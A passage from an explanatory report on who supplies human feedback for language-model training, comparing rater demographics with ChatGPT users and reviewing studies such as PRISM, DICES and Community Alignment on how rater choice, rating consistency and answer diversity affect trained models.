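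In the paper's survey of annotators, 89.1% of respondents identified as male and the median age was 26. The survey was announced on the project's Discord chat server and drew 270 answers, from about 2% of the volunteers. Kilcher and colleagues note that people who were active on Discord at the time were more likely to respond. The share of men among all the volunteers may well be different, but it is unlikely to be close to half unless the respondents were very unrepresentative.

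A small number of enthusiasts also wrote a large part of the dataset, though thousands of people took part. The project probably encouraged this by awarding points and ranking contributors on daily, weekly and all-time leaderboards.

### The users

The best records of who uses the models cover ChatGPT users. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, a team of OpenAI economists and academics, studied a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Language models sorted one message from each conversation into categories, so no researcher read what users had written. By July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week.

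In the first months after the launch in late 2022, about 80% of active users had typically masculine first names. By June 2025 this had fallen to 48%. Inferring gender from names leaves out people whose names don't suggest one and can misclassify others, but these problems are unlikely to explain such a large change. Based on self-reported ages, users under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults.

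Most messages are unrelated to paid work, and their share rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025, mainly because existing users changed their habits. In nearly 80% of conversations, users asked for practical guidance, information or help with writing. Requests for tutoring or teaching made up about 10% of messages, programming 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%.

Most of the customer prompts used to train InstructGPT called for open-ended writing or brainstorming. In the ChatGPT study, 49% of messages sought information or advice, while 40% asked the model to produce something or carry out a task. The categories don't match exactly, but a developer that kept using the InstructGPT prompts would be training for an earlier population's needs.

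Users also differ between products. Chatterji and colleagues cite earlier research in which programming made up 33% of work-related Claude conversations. That figure covers only work use, so it isn't directly comparable with ChatGPT's 4.2%, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a sample representative of one assistant's users would represent the other's poorly.

Users with feminine names also tend to use ChatGPT more for writing and practical guidance, while those with masculine names tend to use it more for technical help and multimedia, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary of the study. A sample with too few women could therefore misrepresent what users ask for, even if men and women would judge the same answers alike.

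The study's own sample is selective because it excludes business, enterprise and education accounts, people who used ChatGPT without logging in, users who said they were under 18, deleted conversations, and everyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. The study therefore can't show whether people who opted out differ from those who didn't, and a developer would need to know that before treating the remaining conversations as representative.

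OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that users with typically feminine names account for over half of usage. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, reports more than one billion users. The share of messages from people over 35 rose in almost every country over the previous year, and by more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia. Multimedia requests reached 7.8% of messages worldwide after OpenAI released a new image generator in April, and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

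Use is also spreading geographically, with especially fast growth in parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania. However, use can grow quickly in a country with few users while that country still accounts for only a small share of messages.

### Raters and users compared

The table combines these records. Blank cells are unknown.

| Group | People described | Men | Under 25 | 55 or older | Country | Setting |
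|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors | 19 of about 40 | 50% | 26% | 5% | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | Paid task |
| Raters for Anthropic's 2022 assistant | 28 | 54% | 7% | 0% | | Paid task |
| People paid to attack Anthropic's models | 115 of 324 | 47% | 0% | 16% | | Paid task |
| Sparrow raters | 533 | 45% | 11% | 12% | All UK residents | Paid task |
| Databricks staff | | | | | | Exercise for their employer |
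| OpenAssistant volunteers | 270 of over 13,500 | 89% | Median age 26 | | | Unpaid |
| ChatGPT users, mid-2025 | Sample of consumer accounts | 48% | Under-26s sent nearly half of adults' messages | | | 73% private, 27% work |

The contractors' gender balance is close to that of ChatGPT's users in 2025. It would have been a poor match for ChatGPT's first users, four-fifths of whom appear to have been men, so the closer match comes from a change in the users rather than in the raters.

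Age is harder to compare because the ChatGPT figure counts messages and the other rows count people. If a quarter of adult users were under 26 and each sent three times as many messages as an older user, the under-26 group would send half of all adult messages. A developer has to decide whether to weight users or messages equally when defining its target population. If every message counts equally, all four groups of paid raters had too few people in their early twenties, which is unexpected given the concern about young crowdworkers in the LaMDA paper.

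The rows also come from different years. The contractors' details date from 2022 or earlier, so the table can't show how well today's raters match today's users. Today's raters may well be more specialized. Lambert reports that people now write demonstrations mainly for the hardest problems. This favours contractors with expert knowledge.

OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's contractors to skip evaluations for which they lacked the expertise, so difficult specialist requests were more likely to be missing from this older data. Expert raters would fix that flaw, but hiring people with advanced degrees to judge everything would widen the gap in education between raters and ordinary users. A chemist can judge a synthesis route better than most users can, but has no special authority on whether a birthday message sounds warm.

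### From a demographic gap to a different judgment

These gaps do not prove that the raters judged answers differently than users would have, because demographic records don't measure how much the groups' preferences differ. For example, men's share is 41 points higher among OpenAssistant's survey respondents than among ChatGPT's users. If men and women differed by 5 points in how often they preferred an answer, training on the volunteers would shift the share of comparisons that answer wins by about 2 points, compared with about 20 points if they differed by 50.

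InstructGPT's data offer weak evidence that many requests don't depend on identity. Annotators labelled only 0.9% of the demonstration prompts as "identity dependent". Among the prompts used for comparisons, 7.7% asked for opinionated content and 1.1% for a moral judgment. These figures give some support for using contractors on everyday requests. However, contractors wrote most of the demonstration prompts themselves, and people can disagree about a reply's length, tone or caution even when the request has nothing to do with identity.

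A demographic match between raters and users proves just as little. The contractor who chose the wrong letter for the tenant would have matched her demographically in any of these surveys. None of the surveys recorded what raters knew about the subject of a request, or whether they had ever needed help with anything like it. To learn how much these traits matter, researchers need individual ratings linked to the raters, which PRISM provides but most older datasets do not.

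## Surveys that link ratings to the people who gave them

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* was, to its authors' knowledge, the first to link people's ratings of language models' answers to detailed surveys of the same people. The ratings are from November and December 2023, and the 21 models, which include GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now so out of date that it no longer matters which one people liked best. The dataset is still useful for seeing how much the ranking changed from one group of people to another.

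### How PRISM collected its ratings

The PRISM team recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, a platform where people do research tasks for pay. They were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. About half belonged to two samples meant to match the UK and US censuses on age, ethnicity and gender, and the team recruited the others from across the rest of the world. But the US sample had too many white and middle-aged people. The team later resampled to correct this, but couldn't fill categories that contained nobody, such as Asian women aged 45 to 54.

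Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from a language model, and 1,396 of them then talked to the models. The team asked each of them for six conversations: two about anything, two about something connected to their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four randomly chosen models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the rating as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The highest-scoring model continued the conversation, giving two answers to choose from at each turn. This produced 8,011 conversations and more than 68,000 scored answers.

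Unlike InstructGPT's contractors, the participants judged answers to their own prompts and had no guidelines about what makes an answer good. Most (84%) had used a language model before, directly or inside another product. But they were doing a paid task that took 70 minutes on average, and they made up many of their questions for it.

PRISM instructed the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, to keep length from dominating the ratings and to avoid tiring participants. This makes the models easier to compare, but it leaves out the choice between short and long answers, on which paid raters and users could easily differ. PRISM could not have detected the disagreement between the tenant who wanted a two-line note and the contractor who chose the thorough letter. Even under the limit, answers that were 100 characters longer scored about 2.7 points higher.

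### What people asked and which models they liked

Software sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics, leaving out the 30% that fitted none of them. The team then tested how well a participant's gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted the topic, after allowing for the type of conversation. About 11% of the relationships were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance alone. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, older people asked more about elections and travel, and people from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans.

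Identity only partly predicts topics. The type of conversation the team requested was also related to every topic except climate change, and people with different backgrounds asked the same things. For example, fourteen participants asked whether God exists, in almost identical words, and seven of them were religious. If topics were the only problem, a developer could fix it by giving its contractors real users' prompts, as OpenAI did for most of InstructGPT's comparisons.

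The choice of raters could still matter if people prefer different answers. The team ranked the models by imagining someone moving from model to model, more often towards those that beat the current one in participants' ratings. A model's score is the share of time that person spends on it. The analysis used 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people, with equal numbers of each conversation type.

The models' ranking changed with the subject of the conversation and the participants' region. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Relative to their overall positions, Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa, a small Llama model seven places lower among those from Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 four places lower among Americans.

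The regional results are weaker evidence than they look. PRISM has only 118 participants born in Africa and 60 born in Asia, not counting the Middle East. In random groups of 100 people drawn from the whole dataset, the scores varied so much that many of the top ten models were hard to rank. Some of the seven-place moves could therefore be due to chance. People in different regions may also have asked about different things, and a model can lose places because it knows little about a subject, even if everyone would judge its answers the same way.

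### Letting a few people choose for everyone

The PRISM team also tested how much the choice of raters could affect other people. They drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the US sample and averaged the scores each person had given each model's opening answers. They then averaged these figures across the group, picked the model with the highest result, and looked up how the whole US sample had rated it. Repeating the draw many times showed how good or bad the outcome tends to be for each group size.

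They did the same with groups of 100 men, 100 white people and 100 people aged 45 or over, and measured the result separately for the people left out. They also repeated everything with a different measure, how often people who saw a model gave it the top score. This measure does not depend on how generously or harshly someone scores.

Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population rated lower. Groups of men picked models that were worse for the US sample as a whole than those picked by mixed groups of the same size, and choosing raters from only one group tended to leave people outside it worse off. The UK results were similar.

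Less expectedly, white-only groups did slightly better than representative groups for the US sample as a whole, but worse for people who were not white. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 70% of a population is white, and white people rate model A 3 points above model B on average, while everyone else rates B 4 points above A. A is then better for the population by 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.9 points. If the difference between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference across 100 people has a standard error of about 2.5. A representative group of 100 would pick A only about 64% of the time, because the 0.9-point gap is small compared with that error. A white-only group, where the gap is 3 points, would pick A about 88% of the time. Picking A more often raises the average rating across the population but lowers it among people who are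 not white.

A bigger representative sample would remove the white-only group's advantage, since 10,000 people would pick model A nearly every time. But the minority would still get the model it likes less, because the developer is choosing a single model by average rating.

No model in PRISM came close to being everyone's favorite. When US participants saw the most popular model alongside three others chosen at random, they gave it the top score 45% of the time, well above the 25% expected by chance but still less than half. The share who would choose it from all 21 models must be lower.

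People in these comparisons chose among finished models, and nobody trained a new one on their ratings. Each company had already shaped its model with other people's feedback, and all 21 models may have shared faults that participants couldn't avoid by choosing a different one. Training a model on men's ratings could change it more or less than switching from one existing model to another. PRISM also notes that its test can't distinguish whether the losses arise because men like different answers to the same question or because they pick models that are good at the subjects men ask about. A developer would need different raters to fix the first problem, but might need only different prompts to fix the second.

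### The same conversations, judged by many people

PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so different people rarely rated exactly the same answer. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google-led project that avoided this problem by having all of its US raters judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The team aimed for equal numbers of raters in twelve groups that combined three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories. After the team removed some raters for poor work, each conversation had 104 judgments, compared with three to five in most projects. A companion set of 990 conversations has 60 to 70 ratings per conversation from people in India and the United States.

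The raters of the 350 conversations answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the team counted that rater's verdict as unsafe. Just over 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

Raters within the same demographic group disagreed substantially, and which group agreed most depended on the measure. White raters agreed most when measured by the share who chose their group's most popular verdict, but Latine raters agreed most on inter-rater reliability, which usually corrects for chance agreement. The correction matters because members of a group that calls nearly everything safe will agree most of the time, even if they never single out the same unsafe conversations. Aroyo and colleagues also found that some traits mattered more than others. Balancing a panel by age, gender and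 race therefore may not balance it by opinion, and one member's opinions poorly predict those of the rest of the group.

DICES also compares the crowd's ratings with those of in-house safety experts, who write the guidelines that raters follow. The experts labelled the same 350 conversations, and their verdict differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of them. The expert chose unsafe and the crowd safe in 30% of the conversations, while the reverse happened in only 4%. Random mistakes would not produce such a lopsided split, so the experts were applying a stricter or otherwise different standard.

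The gap between the crowd's labels and the experts' counts against the crowd only if the raters were supposed to apply the company's judgment, in which case they missed many conversations that it considers unsafe. If they were supposed to show what the public finds acceptable, the experts' labels are a poor substitute for theirs. The experts also knew the company's policies better, which probably explains part of the gap. Some questions concerned matters such as promoting brands or celebrities, where a person who doesn't know the rules may see nothing wrong with an answer that breaks them.

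OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, compared public opinion with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people around the world judged model answers to value-laden prompts. OpenAI reported that participants largely agreed with the Model Spec, and it changed some passages where they did not. This is encouraging about the written rules, but it is a different test from the one in DICES, because contractors and models may apply those rules differently than the company intended. High average agreement can also hide a small group that disagrees on most of the questions that matter to it. OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on, so in Coyne's terms the participants supplied evidence but did not have authority.

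### Whether disagreement means different values

These disagreements may reflect different values, but two people can also give different ratings because they understood the question differently, because one of them was careless, or because neither had an opinion until asked for a number. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that developers should find out which of these explains a disagreement before combining ratings.

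Survey researchers have known for decades that people can answer the same question inconsistently. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same policy question months apart, many of their answers were almost unrelated. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on this research to define four categories, which they illustrate with pairs of scores that one person gave to the same model answer.

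| What a rating may reflect | Example from PRISM | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real opinion | A polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: an opinion formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: something went wrong with the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 91 and 50 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
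| Genuine preference, though perhaps not yet settled | A reply that agreed with a political statement got 63 and 85 | Use it for training and keep the disagreement |

The team looked in PRISM for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same material twice. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 cases, about a fifth of those examined. This count overstates the problem, because the answers were identical in only 65 of the 136, and in the rest the person may have noticed a real difference. The team then narrowed the set to 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were all the same, and judged that 25 were non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 a genuine preference.

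These shares do not show how common each category is among ratings in general, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected large gaps. The labels are also partly circular, because the team decided that nobody could plausibly have a preference about the content of a greeting, and then found that every gap on a greeting or similar pleasantry was a non-attitude. The team treats the scores as coming from different occasions, but PRISM showed two answers from the same model side by side after the opening turn. Several of the examples, such as a reply to someone's thanks for advice, clearly come from the middle of a conversation. Some people may therefore have given both scores on the same screen, which would suggest carelessness more than a change of mind.

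In PRISM's own check, scores for identical answers varied less within one person than between people. In 44 cases, two or more models happened to give the same person identical answers to an opening prompt. The scores differed by 5.8 points on average, and half of the gaps were 1 point or less. In 40 cases, different people scored an identical answer to an identical prompt, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 35.4 points.

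If each score is a person's stable opinion plus some noise, these figures give a rough estimate of the noise. The average squared gap is about 120 between one person's scores and 2,260 between different people's, so noise would account for only about 5% of the variation between people. This is surely too low, because scores given to identical answers on one screen don't capture how opinions drift from day to day. Differences in values don't explain all the remaining variation. Three people gave the same greeting from Claude scores of 1, 24 and 100, and they are unlikely to have held such different principles about greetings. They may have used the slider differently, or one of them may have disliked the greeting's mention of a word limit.

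A test of wording gives clearer evidence that opinions can be unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100, and found three pairs of differently worded requests that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. Two requests for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems received average ratings of 80 and 65, and one person rated them 100 and 0. PluriHarms had already excluded people who failed attention checks, so inattention is a less likely explanation. But with only three pairs, the result depends heavily on the team's judgment that the paired requests were equivalent.

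Random noise in ratings hides some of the difference between groups, whereas wording can create an apparent difference in values. In the earlier example, group A prefers answer x 70% of the time and group B 20%. If one choice in five were a coin flip, the recorded shares would be 66% and 26%. The gap between the groups would shrink from 50 points to 40, even though members of each group would appear to disagree with one another more often. But if one group tends to phrase its requests in more alarming terms, as it could in PRISM, its ratings may seem to reflect different values when only the phrasing differs.

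Raters can also be consistent and still interpret the same term differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each would repeat their own answers if asked again, so repeating questions would not reveal the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters, or testing whether particular questions work differently in different groups.

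Asking people in advance what they value does not avoid these problems. PRISM's participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with little disagreement. They were far more divided about whether a model should reflect their own values, which averaged 54. But these ratings were only weakly related to the reasons participants later gave for choosing an answer. The PRISM team thinks the particular conversations, the models or the design of the task might explain this. A developer that wrote its guidelines from the survey alone could have misjudged which answers the same people would choose.

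### What filtering removes

Dropping people whose ratings may not contain a real preference can change the overall result. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining raters rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than those removed.

The 18.6% is hard to match to the counts in the paper's appendix, which describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took their majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The simulation also didn't test removing half the raters at random, which would have flipped some verdicts too, because five-person votes on borderline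 requests are unstable. The 13-point difference in average ratings is better evidence that the filter changes the result.

It is less clear that the filter removes bad ratings. The measure of inconsistency is the variance of a person's ratings among requests on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, divided by the variance expected if the same person's ratings were grouped at random. A low ratio means that the person rates requests on the same theme similarly. The measure does not compare a person's answers to a repeated question.

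Suppose two raters score five requests about self-harm. One gives 90, 85, 90, 95 and 90, and the other gives 20, 80, 20, 80 and 50. The variances are 10 and 720. If random groups of each person's ratings have a variance of 900, dividing by it gives ratios of about 0.01 and 0.8, so the second rater looks less consistent. But that rater may have noticed that some of the requests came from people trying to avoid injury. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves argue, in their test of wording, that a request with a stated safety purpose should get a lower harm rating. A rater who follows that principle will seem less consistent than one who rates every request about self-harm as highly harmful.

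This could explain why the less consistent raters were also more permissive. Someone who finds most requests on a theme acceptable but a few dangerous will give widely spread ratings, while someone who objects to all of them will give similar ones. Removing the first kind of rater would make the labels stricter but not necessarily more accurate. The permissive raters may also have been less careful, and the data aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out less consistent raters would improve a reward model.

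Age, race, education, income and politics explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, so filtering out inconsistent raters could leave a panel with much the same demographics but fewer people with a permissive view. The theme accounted for about half of the variation that the statistical model's other factors left unexplained, compared with about a ninth for the rater. Better questions on the difficult themes might therefore achieve more than replacing raters.

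Other filters do change a panel's demographics. DICES began with 123 US raters and dropped 19, mainly for working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, which reduced men's share from 50% to 45%. It also removed 6 of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latine raters. These numbers are small, and the men may have been less careful. But the rule about identical labels can also exclude someone who sincerely thinks that all the conversations are safe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from error.

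A developer can partly separate noisy ratings from unusual opinions by asking the same person the same question again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, preferably in a later session and with at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 bill. Raters who contradict themselves on identical material are probably giving noisy answers, whether they are strict or permissive, but those who give the same unusual opinion twice should stay in the data. Giving unreliable ratings less weight is safer than deleting them, and keeping the originals lets the developer check which verdicts changed and whose opinions lost influence.

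## Training experiments that change who gives the feedback

PRISM compared finished models. To find out how the choice of raters affects a new model, researchers have to train models on feedback from different samples of raters and compare them.

### Contractors who produced no training data

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early test of whether people who hadn't trained InstructGPT would also prefer its answers. They hired a second team of contractors from the same vendors. This team produced no training data and took no screening test, but it preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the original team. Its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the original team, so screening contractors for agreement with staff doesn't seem to have made them more alike. However, the two teams may have judged different pairs of answers,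 and people agree more often when one answer is clearly better.

A second test changed whose preferences trained the reward model. The team divided the original contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on four of them and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of preferences for contractors left out of training, compared with 72.4% for contractors included in it.

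Neither figure could have come close to 100%, because the contractors disagreed among themselves. If two contractors agree 72.6% of the time, a model that always predicts the more popular answer will be right between 73% and 84% of the time. The lower figure applies if contractors are unanimous on some pairs of answers and evenly split on the rest, and the higher one applies if they split in the same proportion on every pair.

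These results show that InstructGPT's training transfers to similar contractors, who also judged strangers' requests as a paid task. In the earlier example with groups A and B, a second team with the same mix of raters would have confirmed the first team's mistake. Another contractor would probably have picked the wrong letter for the tenant too.

The comparison with GPT-3 was also easy to judge, because GPT-3 often failed to follow the instruction at all. People can agree that this is bad even if they disagree about length, tone or caution. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say that broader groups of users, and requests on which people disagree, need more study.

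### Classifiers trained on different groups

In *Whose Preferences?*, Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) recruited a more diverse group of 1,000 crowdworkers. Each crowdworker saw pairs of online comments, many of them toxic, that were nearly the same but mentioned different groups of people, such as Catholics in one and women in the other. The crowdworkers said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other, and guessed what the average American would say.

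The table gives the odds that a group accepted unequal treatment of the two comments, divided by the odds for the comparison group. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Groups compared | Own opinion | Guess about the average American |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 38 or over, against under 38 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| Independents, against Democrats | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Republicans, against Democrats | 1.10 (not significant) | 1.13 |
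| High school only, against a bachelor's degree | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| LGBTQ+, against others | 0.94 (not significant) | 1.25 |
| White, against non-White | 0.94 (not significant) | 0.91 |
| Men, against women | 1.01 (not significant) | 0.97 (not significant) |

These effects are modest. If graduates accepted unequal treatment in 30% of their answers, an odds ratio of 0.79 would mean that people with only a high school education accepted it in about 25% of theirs. The effects may be even smaller on typical pairs, because the team chose the 1,500 pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed most.

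Which groups differed depended on whether the question was about crowdworkers' own opinions or the average American's. LGBTQ+ crowdworkers differed from others in their guesses about the average American, but not detectably in their own opinions. Older crowdworkers were less accepting of unequal treatment than younger ones, but more likely to think the average American would accept it. A developer that asks its contractors to predict what customers want may therefore need to balance its panel on different traits than one that asks them for their own views.

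Agis Lerner and colleagues then trained classifiers, based on a small language model called BERT, to predict the answers. They used guesses about the average American as training data because they needed an older dataset to have enough examples, and it contained few personal opinions. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two possible answers, so random guessing scores 50%.

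When tested on answers from everyone, a classifier trained on White raters scored 64.2% and one trained on non-White raters scored 58.3%. A classifier trained on people under 38 scored 62.3%, compared with 56.1% for one trained on older people. Gender made a difference of about one point, and classifiers trained on Democrats and Republicans scored the same.

If each group had a distinct view that a classifier could learn, the classifier trained on a group's ratings should predict that group's answers better than the others do, but often it didn't. The classifier trained on White raters predicted non-White raters' answers better than the one trained on non-White raters did (58.4% versus 55.6%). The classifier trained on younger raters also predicted older raters' answers better than the one trained on older raters did. The choice of raters changed the classifier, but not clearly in the direction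 of those raters' views. White raters outnumbered non-White raters by about 1.6 to 1, which may explain part of their classifier's advantage. The amount of data can't explain the age result, because by the paper's counts there were only about a fifth as many younger raters as older ones.

The team also combined the groups' classifiers by vote, giving each the same weight however many raters had trained it, which is similar to reweighting. This improved accuracy significantly for eight of the nine groups, from 56.5% to 60.5% for non-White raters and from 63.0% to 68.4% for White raters. White raters gained more, although they already supplied most of the data. Combining several classifiers usually improves accuracy no matter who labelled the data, so the equal weighting may explain little of the improvement.

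Work on predicting individual raters' answers gives more reasons for caution. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that the demographic groups that matter vary across datasets. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) points out that some studies credit demographic information with improving predictions without checking whether knowing only who gave each rating would have worked as well.

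### Equal amounts of data from each group

The differences between classifiers are hard to interpret, partly because the groups supplied different amounts of data. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training on the same number of ratings from each group.

Researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts. Each person rated five answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The answers came from an open model without safety filtering, so many of them were objectionable. The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. They repeated this with seven starting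 models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and pooled the results.

They also varied how they collected and processed the ratings, so the effect of the raters can be compared with the effects of these other decisions. The table shows how far apart the resulting models' scores were. The paper describes the first three differences as percentage points, which suggests that 0.05 is about 5 points.

| What changed | Quality measured | Difference between the models |
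|---|---|---|
| Liberal or conservative raters | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| White or Black raters | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Women or men as raters | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| A five-point scale or a yes-or-no scale | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| All ratings or a majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| Direct preference optimization or a reinforcement learning method, GRPO | Toxicity | 0.139 |
| All ratings or only unanimous ones | Toxicity | 0.203 |

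Changing the raters' demographics had about as much effect as changing the rating scale, and less than changing how the team handled disagreement. Requiring agreement looks more harmful in the last row than it is, because raters were unanimous on only about 15% of the answers, so that model had much less training data. A smaller number of labels doesn't explain why majority voting did poorly, because averaging the ratings also left one label per answer and reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping every rating. If three people rate an answer's toxicity as 1, 1 and 5, a majority vote records a 1, while the average is 2.3, which preserves some of the third person's objection.

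In all three demographic comparisons, training on ratings from the group that judged answers more harshly produced the model with the better score. For example, women rated the answers as more toxic than men did, and training on women's ratings produced a less toxic model. The scores came from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but they don't show which model the participants themselves would have preferred. A model trained on Black participants' ratings could suit Black users better and still get a lower emotional awareness score from GPT-4o-mini.

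The experiment is good evidence that the demographics of the people giving feedback can change a model's behaviour even when the amount of data stays the same. The size of the effect is less certain for other subjects, because gender-related prompts probably divide people more than recipe requests do. The models tested were also small.

### When the answers are too alike

Raters can only express a difference in values if the answers they see differ in those values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta, found that the answers often don't differ in this way.

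The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or writing help, and picked one of four answers to each. One answer was a Llama model's ordinary reply, and the team chose the other three to represent the two ends and the middle of a value dimension.

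The main analysis used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and authority, to secular-rational ones. For example, a reply to someone who is grieving might suggest drawing strength from their faith, or offer secular advice about giving themselves time to heal. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and diversity.

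People within every country varied widely on both dimensions, and country of residence explained little of the variation. Adding countries to a panel would therefore do little to capture these differences.

The team then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models favoured secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of the participants had preferences within the range the models covered.

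This matters for training because developers usually generate the answers for a comparison by running one model several times with some randomness. When Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four answers this way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival answer. They proposed negatively correlated sampling, which makes similar answers less likely to appear in the same set. In their version, one model writes all four answers at once and is told that they should "represent diverse values". This raised the averages to 60% and 53%.

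To test the effect on training, the team took the opening prompts from PRISM and compared three sources of answers: a Llama model sampled repeatedly, PRISM's original 21 models, and a Llama model using the new method. GPT-4o acted as the rater and always chose the answer closest to one particular value. This is the most extreme change in sample composition possible, because every comparison reflects the same value. GPT-4o then judged how often the trained model's answers were closer to that value than the original model's. A result of 50% means training made no difference. The table shows the results of direct preference optimization on the smaller of two Llama models.

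| Value the rater favoured | One model sampled repeatedly | PRISM's 21 models | Diverse answers written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

With repeated sampling, feedback from a rater who always favoured traditional values did not shift the model's values. The new method did best in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, training method and model size. The exception was steering the smaller model towards survival values with ten examples in its prompt.

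GPT-4o both chose the training answers and scored the results, and it matched the team's own labels only 86% of the time on the first dimension and 78% on the second. Using the same judge for both steps is reasonable here because the experiment tested whether a model could learn the judge's preference at all. The experiment doesn't show that people with traditional values would like the resulting model.

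As in the example with groups A and B, the mix of raters matters only where the groups' preferences differ. If both answers to the grieving person are secular, religious and non-religious raters may both split evenly between them, and changing the mix of raters then can't affect the result. A developer therefore gains little by paying for a diverse panel if the answers it rates are nearly identical. With repeated sampling, a thousand prompts would give the panel only about 150 sets that contain a traditional answer, compared with about 600 under the new method.

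The same reasoning weakens any experiment in which two groups' feedback produces similar models, since the answers they compared may have given them nothing to disagree about. InstructGPT's contractors, for instance, mostly ranked answers from versions of a single model.

Diverse answers may also have a drawback. Oko and colleagues showed that RLHF's worst-case loss for the average user grows as the compared answers move away from what the starting model would produce, which this method is designed to make them do. Mixing diverse and ordinary answers is a sensible compromise, and Zhang and colleagues used three diverse answers and one ordinary one in the first turn of the conversations they collected next.

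That collection, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Raters were told to rely only on their own opinions.

The team wanted raters who resembled each country's users of generative AI in age, gender, education and ethnicity, but it only partly succeeded, even though it worked for a large company and paid $28 to $90 an hour. In India, 69% of the raters were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. Everyone had to know some English, partly so that staff could check their written explanations, and this probably excluded many people with less education. After a second round of recruitment, the team could form a subset of 2,215 people balanced by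 age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education.

### Rules from a sample of the public

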